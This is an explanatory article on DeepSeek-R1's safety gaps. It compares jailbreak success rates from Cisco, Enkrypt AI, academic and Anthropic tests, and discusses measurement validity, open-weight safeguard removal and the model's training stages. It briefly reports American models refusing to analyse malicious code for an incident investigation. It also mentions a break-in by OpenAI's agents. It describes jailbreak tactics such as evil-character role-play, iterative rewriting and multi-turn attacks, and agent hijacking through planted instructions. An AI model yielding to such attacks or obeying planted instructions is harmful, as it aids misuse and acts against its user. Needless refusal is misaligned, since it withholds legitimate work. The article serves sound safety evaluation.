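# Safety gaps in DeepSeek-R1 and other fast-follower reasoning models

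## What DeepSeek-R1 is, and what a safety gap means

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained it, mostly by reinforcement learning, as a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months earlier. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. Outside testers then found that attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded far more often with R1 than with o1.

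DeepSeek was in this case a fast follower, a developer that reproduces a leading laboratory's new capability within months of its first release. The test results raised the question of whether such developers catch up as quickly in safety as in capability. The answer depends largely on what "safety" means, because people use the word for several different complaints about R1.

### How close R1 came to o1

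In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. A program can score mathematics problems by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, whose training rewarded only correct answers and a fixed layout. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. R1 went through further training stages, one of which also scored answers for harmlessness.

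OpenAI (2024) announced o1-preview, the early version of its reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The full o1 followed on 5 December, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *o1* page in the model database of Epoch AI, a research group, gives 17 December, which is also the date in the version name that DeepSeek used in its comparisons. Verdict reported that DeepSeek had previewed its own model in November. So R1 arrived a little over four months after o1-preview and less than seven weeks after o1. The capability lag is the number of months between a frontier model and the first follower to match it on a stated set of tests, and here it was very short.

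On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek reports 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1, a difference of less than a tenth of one problem on a fifteen-problem paper. o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it found OpenAI's API hard to reach from mainland China, so small differences mean little. Even so, the two models clearly performed at a similar level in mathematics. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports much lower AIME 2024 scores for o1-preview (44.6%) and for GPT-4o, the company's standard chat model at the time (9.3%).

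### What a downloaded copy keeps

A language model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. R1 has 671 billion of them. OpenAI keeps o1's weights on its own machines, and users send text in and get text back. R1 is an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek published its weights. It did so under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, and DeepSeek (2025) invited users to "distill & commercialize freely". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. People often call open-weight models open source, but Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that their developers don't usually release the training data or code.

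A developer can protect a model against misuse by training refusal behaviour into its weights, and every copy includes this model-level safeguard. An operator can also run a filter or monitor around the model, but that system-level safeguard doesn't come with downloaded weights.

Suppose that someone types a request for bomb-making instructions into DeepSeek's own chat site. The text goes to the model, and the model may refuse, because DeepSeek trained it to refuse such things. If it answers instead, the service has another chance. As DeepSeek describes its filter in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, software compares the user's message with a list of terms that often occur in dangerous or unethical requests. When it finds a match, it passes the whole exchange to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, along with a set of written safety rules. DeepSeek-V3 judges whether the answer breaks them, and on that judgement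 the service can withdraw the answer. DeepSeek can also change the list, the rules or R1 itself at any time, and the change reaches every user of the site at once. (This description comes from a revision of the paper that postdates the launch, so it does not establish what the site ran in January 2025.)

Now suppose the same person sends the same request to a copy of R1 on a rented server. The model has the same weights and the same trained tendency to refuse, but there is no list of terms or second model to filter the exchange, and DeepSeek never learns of the request. Any answer the model gives reaches the user. DeepSeek acknowledges this weakness of locally run models and advises developers who build services on R1 to add a comparable filter. A company with customers and a reputation may well do so, but someone who wants the bomb-making instructions won't.

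Users can also remove the one remaining safeguard. DeepSeek warns that further training can undo a public model's safety protections, and Hall lists removing safeguards among the things that open weights let users do. DeepSeek also can't recall a release. It could delete the download page or publish a safer successor, but neither step would change the copies people have already downloaded. A flaw found after release stays in each of those copies until its owner replaces it.

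### How testers measure a safeguard

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Testers usually sum up the results of jailbreaking as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on a stated test that the model ends up answering. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the parts of such a test formally. In a slightly simplified form of their notation,

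ASR = (1/n) × Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ )

where P₁ to Pₙ are the harmful requests, τ is the attack, which rewrites each request, L is the system under test with all its settings, and J is the judge, which returns 1 if the response counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if it doesn't. Change any of these and the rate can change, even though the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons fail for this reason: the two rates estimate different quantities, or they measure the intended quantity badly.

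The requests matter because a test of questions about weapons measures something different from a test of requests for copyrighted song lyrics. The number of requests matters too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats the standard statistical warning that small tests give wide confidence intervals. For example, a model that answers 10 of 50 requests has a measured rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%.

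Agent hijacking shows most clearly how much a test's result depends on the attack used. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email account. An attacker hijacks it by planting instructions in material it will read, so that it acts against its user. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, tried this on an agent built on the American company Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well on earlier hijacking tests. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack, which CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed against that model, succeeded 81% of the time. A low success rate may therefore mean only that little effort went into the attack.

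Repeated attempts also help the attacker. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five hijacking tasks instead of one, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the 57% average must include some cases that resisted nearly every attempt.

The measured gap also depends on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two small models under one attack. A model's attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. One judge rated the first model as weaker, another rated the second as weaker, and a human annotator found little difference between them. When Wan and colleagues tested a much stronger attack, all eight judges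 agreed that it was stronger, but their estimates of its lead on the same model ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge can therefore create or reverse a difference of a few points. Only a very bad judge would reverse a difference of fifty, though the exact size of even a large gap is somewhat uncertain.

The last variable is how the model is served, and with R1 it is the most contentious. Nobody outside OpenAI has o1's weights, so outside testers can only test it through OpenAI's service, with whatever filters OpenAI runs. They can test R1 either through DeepSeek's service or by running the weights without it, and DeepSeek's own later figures for the two arrangements differ enormously. Comparing R1 without the service to hosted o1 is not a fair test of how well the two companies trained their models to refuse, since filters may account for part of o1's result. It is a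 fair comparison of what each company has made available to a person who means harm, because that person can get R1's weights but not o1's.

In a public contest that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and succeeded at least once against each model. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply in how often they were hijacked, and that more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Testing a robust model with attacks tuned on a weaker one is therefore likely to understate how vulnerable the robust model is.

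A model with a low ASR may also refuse legitimate requests. One that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, but nobody would use it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Hall, the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

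### Three complaints under one name

The most serious complaint about R1 is that it resists misuse poorly, answering requests that could help someone do harm. The relevant measure is the safeguard gap, the difference in attack success rate between a follower and frontier models on the same test. Agent hijacking is also a form of misuse, although it usually harms the model's own user.

Political censorship is nearly the reverse problem. The model declines to answer, or gives an official line, when a truthful answer would harm nobody. Training a model to refuse more often would lower its attack success rate but might well make its censorship worse, so a single "safety score" covering both would be close to meaningless. But the same mechanism can block harmful answers and censor political ones. The written rules for DeepSeek's filter forbid advice on making weapons, and they also require answers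 to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which for a Chinese company leaves room for political limits.

The remaining complaint is more about DeepSeek than about R1. The company released the model without published safety tests, so users had to take its safety on trust or test it themselves. The lack of published tests doesn't show that R1 was unsafe, since a developer can publish nothing about a safe model.

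Critics could call this an omission because OpenAI had published a system card for o1, a document that describes the tests a developer ran on a model before release and their results. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists o1's card among several that describe the company's red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. OpenAI also published a table of safety results on the day it released o1-preview. On StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test where higher is better, o1-preview scored 84 out of 100, up from 22 for GPT-4o. On a harder set of harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% to 93.4%. o1-preview also complied slightly more often than GPT-4o with harmless requests that look dangerous, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

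Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) and UK AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), tested o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before its public release. NIST published a summary on 18 December 2024. The US team found, for instance, that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the older models.

This was a modest standard. OpenAI ran and reported the jailbreak tests itself, and the figures in its September table describe the preview, not the finished o1. The two institutes measured what o1 could do in hacking, biology and software development, not how reliably it refused, so their work is not evidence that o1 resisted jailbreaks. The standard did require the developer to publish some figures at release, which other people could then dispute.

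DeepSeek's announcement of R1 gave benchmark results, licence terms and prices per million tokens, but no safety results. The safety report now in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper uses scores the company collected in April 2025, three months after the launch. People outside DeepSeek were the first to measure the model's resistance to attack. The developer of a closed model can still fix problems for every user when tests come three months late, but R1's weights had been public since January, so DeepSeek could not fix the copies people had already downloaded.

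## The first outside tests of R1, January and February 2025

The first outside results appeared on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, when Kela, a cybercrime intelligence firm, announced that its researchers had jailbroken the model in a wide range of scenarios. Kela called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). One of its methods was to have the model answer as an evil character who ignores the rules. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported that other security firms had also jailbroken R1, using old methods that rival developers had already addressed. These examples show that R1 can be jailbroken, as almost every model can, but not how often attacks succeed. Three groups soon measured that by running many attacks and counting the successes.

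### Fifty requests out of fifty

Cisco, the American networking company, ran the best-known test with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The results came out on Friday 31 January (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). The team took its requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours that researchers use to compare attacks and defences. Its seven categories, which the success rate counts equally, are cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm.

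The researchers drew 50 of the 400 behaviours at random and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each. They counted a success whenever the program found a jailbreak, which suggests that it could try several versions of a request. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. To make the results reproducible, the team set every model to a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

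R1 gave an affirmative answer to all 50 requests, but Cisco did not report whether those answers were correct or useful. The whole assessment cost less than $50, so each of R1's answers cost less than a dollar.

The other five models' rates appear in a chart in Cisco's post. Press reports agree on four of them but not on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 26%, while Capacity, which reproduced the chart, gives 36%. The higher figure is almost certainly right. SecurityWeek puts every model other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. In ITPro's own breakdown, Claude answered 87.5% of the cybercrime requests and an average of about 26% in the other categories, so its overall rate should be well above 26%. Seven of eight cybercrime requests and 11 of the other 42 would make 18 of 50, or exactly 36%.

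| Model | Requests answered, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval | Paired test against R1 (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 87–99% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 74–93% | 0.016 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 50–76% | below 0.0001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 24–50% | below 0.0001 |
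| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 16–40% | below 0.0001 |

The rates in this table come from Cisco's test, and the counts, intervals and p-values follow from them by arithmetic.

The attack's 50 successes in 50 tries against R1 are compatible with any true success rate from about 93% up, for this particular attack and requests like HarmBench's. If the true rate were r and the tries were independent, the chance of 50 successes would be r⁵⁰. For r = 0.97 that is about 22%, so a model that resisted three requests in a hundred could still plausibly fail all 50. For r = 0.90 it is only about 0.5%. The chance reaches 2.5%, the usual cut-off at one end of a 95% interval, when r is about 0.93.

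Comparing R1 with another model requires a different calculation. Cisco's description suggests, but does not quite state, that every model faced the same 50 requests. If so, only the requests on which two models behaved differently help show which is weaker. If the two were equally vulnerable, each would be the weaker one on about half of those requests. R1 answered everything, so it was the weaker one on every request that another model resisted. Llama resisted two requests, and the probability that two equally vulnerable models would differ in the same direction both times is 2 × (½)² = 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference. For GPT-4o, which resisted seven, the probability is 2 × (½)⁷, or about 0.016.

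So the test distinguishes R1 from GPT-4o but not from Llama. Even the GPT-4o result is not overwhelming, because a strict correction for making five comparisons would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. An unpaired test, which would apply if the models had faced different requests, gives nearly the same p-values (0.5 for Llama and 0.012 for GPT-4o). To distinguish R1 from Llama at the usual threshold, Cisco would have needed at least six requests that Llama resisted and R1 answered, which would take a sample of about 150 at Llama's measured rate of resistance.

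### R1 and the Western models

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". One of those models, Llama, resisted two of the fifty requests. An early commenter on the post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1.

Cisco's figures don't support a contrast between Chinese and Western models as classes, since Cisco tested only one Chinese model and the Western results varied widely. Attack success rates for the five Western models ranged from 26% to 96%, and OpenAI's two models were 60 points apart. Meta's Llama, whose weights are published like R1's, had a result statistically indistinguishable from R1's. The test does show that two American models, from different developers, resisted this attack most of the time, and that R1 did far worse. One of the two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was not a reasoning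 model, so a developer evidently didn't need o1's kind of training to reach that level.

Three days later, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported that R1's guardrails were easy to remove, but that the same was true of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to train further. Good resistance to jailbreaks gives little protection against a person who can retrain the model.

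How well Western models resist attacks has also continued to depend on the type of attack. In 2026 Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using both single messages and attacks spread over a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the conversational attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time, about ten times the lowest rate in the group. The two methods also ranked the models differently. Cisco's January 2025 ranking used a single automated method, and another method might have changed the order, particularly near the top, where the rates are close.

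Cisco went further than its data when it suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. ITPro noted no direct evidence for the link. The experiment compared finished models from different companies. Testing the idea would require at least a comparison with DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on.

### Eleven times o1

Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells AI security software, announced its results on the same Friday. For its *Red Teaming Report* (2025), testers tried to get R1 to produce hate speech and self-harm, sexual and criminal content. They hid some requests inside stories. For others, they used a more advanced method that repeatedly rewrote the request based on the model's replies. They succeeded in 45% of these "harmful tests". Enkrypt AI rated R1 as 11 times as vulnerable as o1, six times as vulnerable as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and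 two and a half times as vulnerable as GPT-4o. Those ratios imply success rates of about 4% for o1, 7.5% for Claude 3 Opus and 18% for GPT-4o.

The elevenfold ratio in the press release's headline was the largest that Enkrypt AI found. In a test of insecure and malicious code, 78% of attacks on R1 succeeded, 4.5 times o1's rate but only 1.25 times GPT-4o's. Attempts to obtain chemical, biological and cybersecurity information succeeded 13% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with o1. R1 produced toxic text in 6.68% of tests, 2.5 times as often as o1. In the social bias tests, 83% of attacks on R1 succeeded, but o1 and GPT-4o did about as badly.

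Enkrypt AI did not state how many prompts it used, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for these figures. That matters most for the headline ratio, because it divides by a very small number. If Enkrypt AI had tried 100 prompts on each model and counted 45 successes against R1 and 4 against o1, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 4 to 30. R1 would still be clearly worse, but "eleven times" would be only a rough estimate of how much worse.

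Some of the successes may also have been fairly harmless. The example in the report's section on chemical and biological content is about how mustard gas acts on DNA, and Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* noted that scientists have studied and known about this for years. Whether such an answer counts as a success depends on the judge.

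### Ordinary requests to a smaller model

The lowest figure for R1 came from an academic study, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) gave 1,260 unsafe requests to a version of R1 and to o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model that the public could not yet use. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). The 95% intervals are about 10% to 14% for R1 and 0.7% to 2.0% for o3-mini, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

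The team's software, ASTRAL, uses a language model to write three requests for each combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. The subjects include terrorism, theft and self-harm. The styles include slang, misspellings, technical language and role-play, and the kinds of persuasion include citing an expert and quoting statistics. Arrieta and colleagues left out adversarial jailbreaks because such attacks "do not typically represent the interactions that general LLM users employ". Role-play resembles some jailbreaks in a milder form, and it and technical language were the two styles that produced the most unsafe answers from the DeepSeek model. But ASTRAL had written every request in November 2024, two months before R1's release, and did not change any of them in response to a refusal.

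The DeepSeek model was the "70b" version, the largest the university's computers could run. It has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as R1, and is a different model. DeepSeek made it by distilling R1 into one of Meta's existing Llama models, so its refusals may come partly from Meta's earlier safety training. The 12% figure is good evidence about this model, which many people ran on their own machines under the name DeepSeek-R1, but only indirect evidence about R1 itself.

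The comparison with o3-mini has another weakness. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the 1,260 requests as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, and the researchers counted all of those as safe. The DeepSeek model ran on a university server without any filter. o3-mini gave unsafe answers to 15 (2.2%) of the 695 requests that got through. To match the DeepSeek model's total, it would also have had to give unsafe answers to 136 of the blocked requests, or about 24% of them. This is possible, since a filter presumably blocks the worst requests, but it would be about eleven times the rate for the requests that got through.

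Arrieta and colleagues had also put the same requests to older OpenAI models when the service did not block requests in this way, which allows a better comparison. Before any manual check, their automated judge flagged 59 answers from GPT-4 as unsafe, 79 from GPT-4o and 161 from the DeepSeek model. Without the filter, the difference was a factor of two to three instead of ten. Among the OpenAI models, only GPT-3.5 seemed worse than DeepSeek's.

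The number of unsafe answers also does not show how bad each one was. Many of o3-mini's unsafe answers were borderline, while the DeepSeek model's were mostly clear-cut and often excessively detailed. The researchers acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They also did not check the answers that their automated judge had rated safe, so both totals may be too low.

### From 12% to 100%

These tests produced rates for R1, or a model bearing its name, of 12%, 45% and 100%. A fourth company, AppSOC, reported a 91% failure rate for jailbreaking, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*. The rates are not directly comparable because the testers measured different things. Cisco's program searched for a way past each refusal and needed to find only one, whereas ASTRAL asked each question once. Cisco counted affirmative answers to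 requests a model ought to refuse. ASTRAL's requests include many on politics and mildly unethical conduct, which a model can answer safely without refusing. The 70b model may also have been better at refusing than the full R1.

No one varied these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions can't be calculated. But all three tests with published comparisons included GPT-4o, which serves as a rough baseline.

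| Test | R1 | OpenAI reasoning model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 100% | 26% (o1-preview) | 86% |
| Enkrypt AI, harmful content | 45% | about 4% (o1) | about 18% |
| Arrieta and colleagues | 12% (70b version) | 1.2% (o3-mini) | about 6% (not manually confirmed) |

GPT-4o's rate was 86% in Cisco's test and 6% in ASTRAL, an even steeper drop than R1's. A change of DeepSeek model cannot explain GPT-4o's drop, so most of the spread in R1's results probably comes from how hard each tester tried to elicit harmful answers.

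Headline comparisons can also mislead. The gap between R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models was 74 percentage points in Cisco's test, 41 in Enkrypt AI's and 11 in ASTRAL, while the ratios were about 4, 11 and 10. A weak attack rarely succeeds against a resistant model, so dividing by that model's tiny rate gives a large ratio. A strong attack gives a wide gap in points but a smaller ratio. By either measure, R1 was much worse than OpenAI's reasoning models and somewhat worse than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released eight months before R1.

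### Testers with something to sell

Cisco and Enkrypt AI both sell protection against the problem they reported. Cisco's post mentions its AI Defense product and recommends that businesses buy third-party guardrails. Enkrypt AI's report ends with a checklist of guardrails, monitoring and continuous testing, and the company's chief executive repeated the advice to Computer Weekly. A company in this position benefits from alarming results. It can choose a strong attack, lead with its most dramatic ratio, or publish quickly while a model is in the news.

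A company that sells guardrails gains when any model fails, which is a good reason to distrust the size of the headline figures but a weaker reason to distrust the ranking. Cisco's chart was nearly as unflattering to Meta and OpenAI's GPT-4o as it was to DeepSeek. Arrieta and colleagues, who were not selling guardrails, found the same ranking with a very different method. They disclosed their own connection to OpenAI, which had given them o3-mini through its early-access programme for safety testers.

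Outsiders can't check the commercial results, which is a more serious problem. Cisco did not describe its attack in enough detail for others to repeat it, and deferred the explanation to a follow-up post. Enkrypt AI did not even disclose how many prompts it used. Arrieta and colleagues published their requests and the models' responses, so anyone can check the 12% figure by going through the responses.

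### Amodei on bioweapons

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, discussed DeepSeek on the ChinaTalk podcast in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, which appeared on 5 February (Schneider, 2025). Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that a person could not easily find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model was about the worst Anthropic had ever tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating such information. He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way".

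Amodei did not give the number of questions, the scores or the model version, and Anthropic's later statements were milder. In a submission to the White House on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that R1 had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made the malicious purpose clear. This is a weaker claim than Amodei's, which was that R1 had no blocks at all. Anthropic also acknowledged in the submission that the model did not show capabilities directly relevant to national security.

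In June, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, gave figures to a committee of the US House of Representatives. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) describes both R1 and its May update, R1-0528, as "rarely refusing" such questions, but gives a count only for the update. R1-0528 refused four of 24 expert-level questions that specialists had rated as concerning, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic's models therefore failed to refuse about half of the questions, and with so few questions, R1-0528's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. The gap is probably real, but much narrower than Amodei's remark suggested. Neither the testimony nor Clark's later written answers to the committee include a refusal count for the January model, which is the one people had in mind when they quoted Amodei.

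Anthropic also had an interest in how lawmakers took these results. It competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei and Clark both used the occasion to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But some of what Clark disclosed makes R1 look less dangerous. In a set of tests on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the original R1 scored about 17 out of 100, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1, scored about 50. The one exception was the hardest questions from one test of biological weaponization, on which the R1 models beat the newest Claude models. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers from that September, Clark (2025) concluded that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks".

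Anthropic's evidence is more about how readily R1 answered than how dangerous its answers were. Amodei had made the same distinction in February, when he warned that models' answers might become dangerous later that year or the next.

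## Why R1 gave way, and what retraining repaired

The early tests measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, but they could not show why. DeepSeek may have done too little safety training, or training for reasoning may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. R1 also shows users its reasoning, which can contain harmful material even when the final answer is a refusal. Or the main problem may be that downloaded copies run without a filter. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and comparing R1 with closely related models helps to separate them.

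### Where safety entered R1's training

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) traces R1 back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A base model can continue a text but has not yet learned to hold a conversation or refuse a request. DeepSeek trained its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base in a different way, so R1 never had V3's refusals to lose.

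DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which produced the experimental R1-Zero. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of G answers to each question. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method then computes the answer's "advantage" over the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. R1-Zero's rewards depended only on correctness and layout, so nothing in this training encouraged or discouraged refusals. GRPO can strengthen a refusal only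 if it appears among the sampled answers, so it can do little to increase refusals in a model that hardly ever refuses.

R1 itself went through four further stages, which the *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes in detail.

| Stage | Starting model | Training material | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | V3-Base | Thousands of long chains of thought in a readable style | None described |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Cold-start model | Mathematics, code, science and logic problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | None described |
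| Supervised fine-tuning | V3-Base again | 804,745 sample answers | No separate category |
| Final reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned model | Reasoning problems, with general requests added near the end | 12,000 harmlessness questions |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers. About 600,000 of R1's samples were correct solutions written by the model from the previous training stage. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of the full set. The 177,812 general samples covered tasks such as creative writing, factual questions and role-play. DeepSeek reused some of V3's training data for these general samples, so they may include some refusals, but safety was not a separate category.

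Safety clearly enters R1's training only in the final stage. DeepSeek trained two reward models to score answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It trained the harmlessness model on 106,000 prompts. The final stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the two models' scores as rewards only in the last 400. The 12,000 harmlessness questions were less than a tenth of all its reinforcement-learning prompts.

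That last stage of training was enough to change R1's behaviour, but it evidently taught R1 to refuse some ordinary factual questions. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 63.7% and V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score mainly to its refusing certain questions after the safety training, and estimated that R1 would have scored over 70% without that training.

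### R1 against V3

If training for reasoning weakens refusals, R1 should be easier to misuse than V3. Several groups have compared the two models, though this isn't a clean test because DeepSeek trained them differently from the base model onwards.

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, built CNSafe, a set of 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services. They tested V3 and the full-size R1 on these cases in both Chinese and English. Two language models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The table gives attack success rates for direct requests, without any jailbreak.

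| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of "core socialist values" | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infringement of rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| Average | 9.3% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 62.2% |

R1 did worse than V3 in all eight comparisons. It resisted most direct requests in Chinese but gave unsafe answers to most of them in English. (The first category includes terrorism and incitement to violence, but also subversion of the regime, so some of its "unsafe" answers may be merely political.)

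Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 percentage points between the two languages and describe it as a pattern in both models. Almost all of the gap comes from R1, whose average rate was 40 points higher in English. V3's was less than four points higher, and in one category V3 did slightly better in English. The shared base model can't easily explain a gap that only R1 shows. Perhaps most of DeepSeek's harmlessness questions for R1 were in Chinese. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper says only that its reinforcement-learning questions were in Chinese or English, without giving the proportions.

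The order reversed when Ying and colleagues combined their requests with common jailbreak methods. V3 then gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories, while R1's rates were typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. People checked all of these answers, so a faulty automated judge probably doesn't explain the reversal. An attacker would usually succeed with either model, but if reasoning training had made R1 generally weaker, one would expect its rates to be higher than V3's.

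Researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom also found mixed results in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). They used CHiSafetyBench, a set of questions based on the same Chinese standard. R1 scored 71.4% and V3 84.2% on multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can identify risky content. On risky questions that a model should decline, R1 refused 67.6% and V3 59.8%. The judges rated none of R1's answers as harmful and 0.43% of V3's, probably two answers, since the published percentages imply a set of about 460 questions.

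R1 may have scored poorly on multiple-choice questions partly because it didn't always choose an option. When asked whether a man who had posted "evidence" of the Philippines' claim to a disputed reef was inciting secession, R1 recited China's official position instead of answering yes or no. Zhang and colleagues call this a safe response, but a multiple-choice test would presumably mark it wrong. Such questions belong to the category on violations of values, where R1 fell furthest below V3, scoring 64.9% compared with V3's 92.0%.

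R1's rate of harmful answers in Chinese was zero in one study and averaged 22.5% in another, although both sets of questions came from the same standard. Differences in how the questions were worded or what the judges counted as harmful must explain most of the gap. Neither figure is much use as an absolute measure of R1's safety. The comparison between R1 and V3 within each study is more reliable, because each study used the same questions and judges for both models.

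*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, testing five models in English with GPT-4o as the main judge. AirBench, its largest test, has 5,694 requests based on government regulations and company policies. The three cybersecurity tests measured whether models would help with attacks, run or write malicious code, or carry on a deceptive conversation with a simulated victim. The remaining tests used jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text to override a model's instructions. All figures below are percentages of unsafe outcomes, so lower is better.

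| Test (number of cases) | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | R1's 70B version | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (5,694) | 61.2 | 48.4 | 47.1 | 54.0 | 29.9 |
| Help with cyberattacks (377) | 85.4 | 92.6 | 72.9 | 77.7 | 19.1 |
| Malicious code (500) | 17.8 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 4.6 |
| Phishing conversations (200) | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 5 |
| Jailbreaks (810) | 84.6 | 73.9 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 56.6 |
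| Prompt injection (251) | 34.3 | 40.2 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 15.5 |

R1 did better than V3 on AirBench and jailbreaks, but much worse on malicious code. The difference on prompt injection is small enough to be due to chance.

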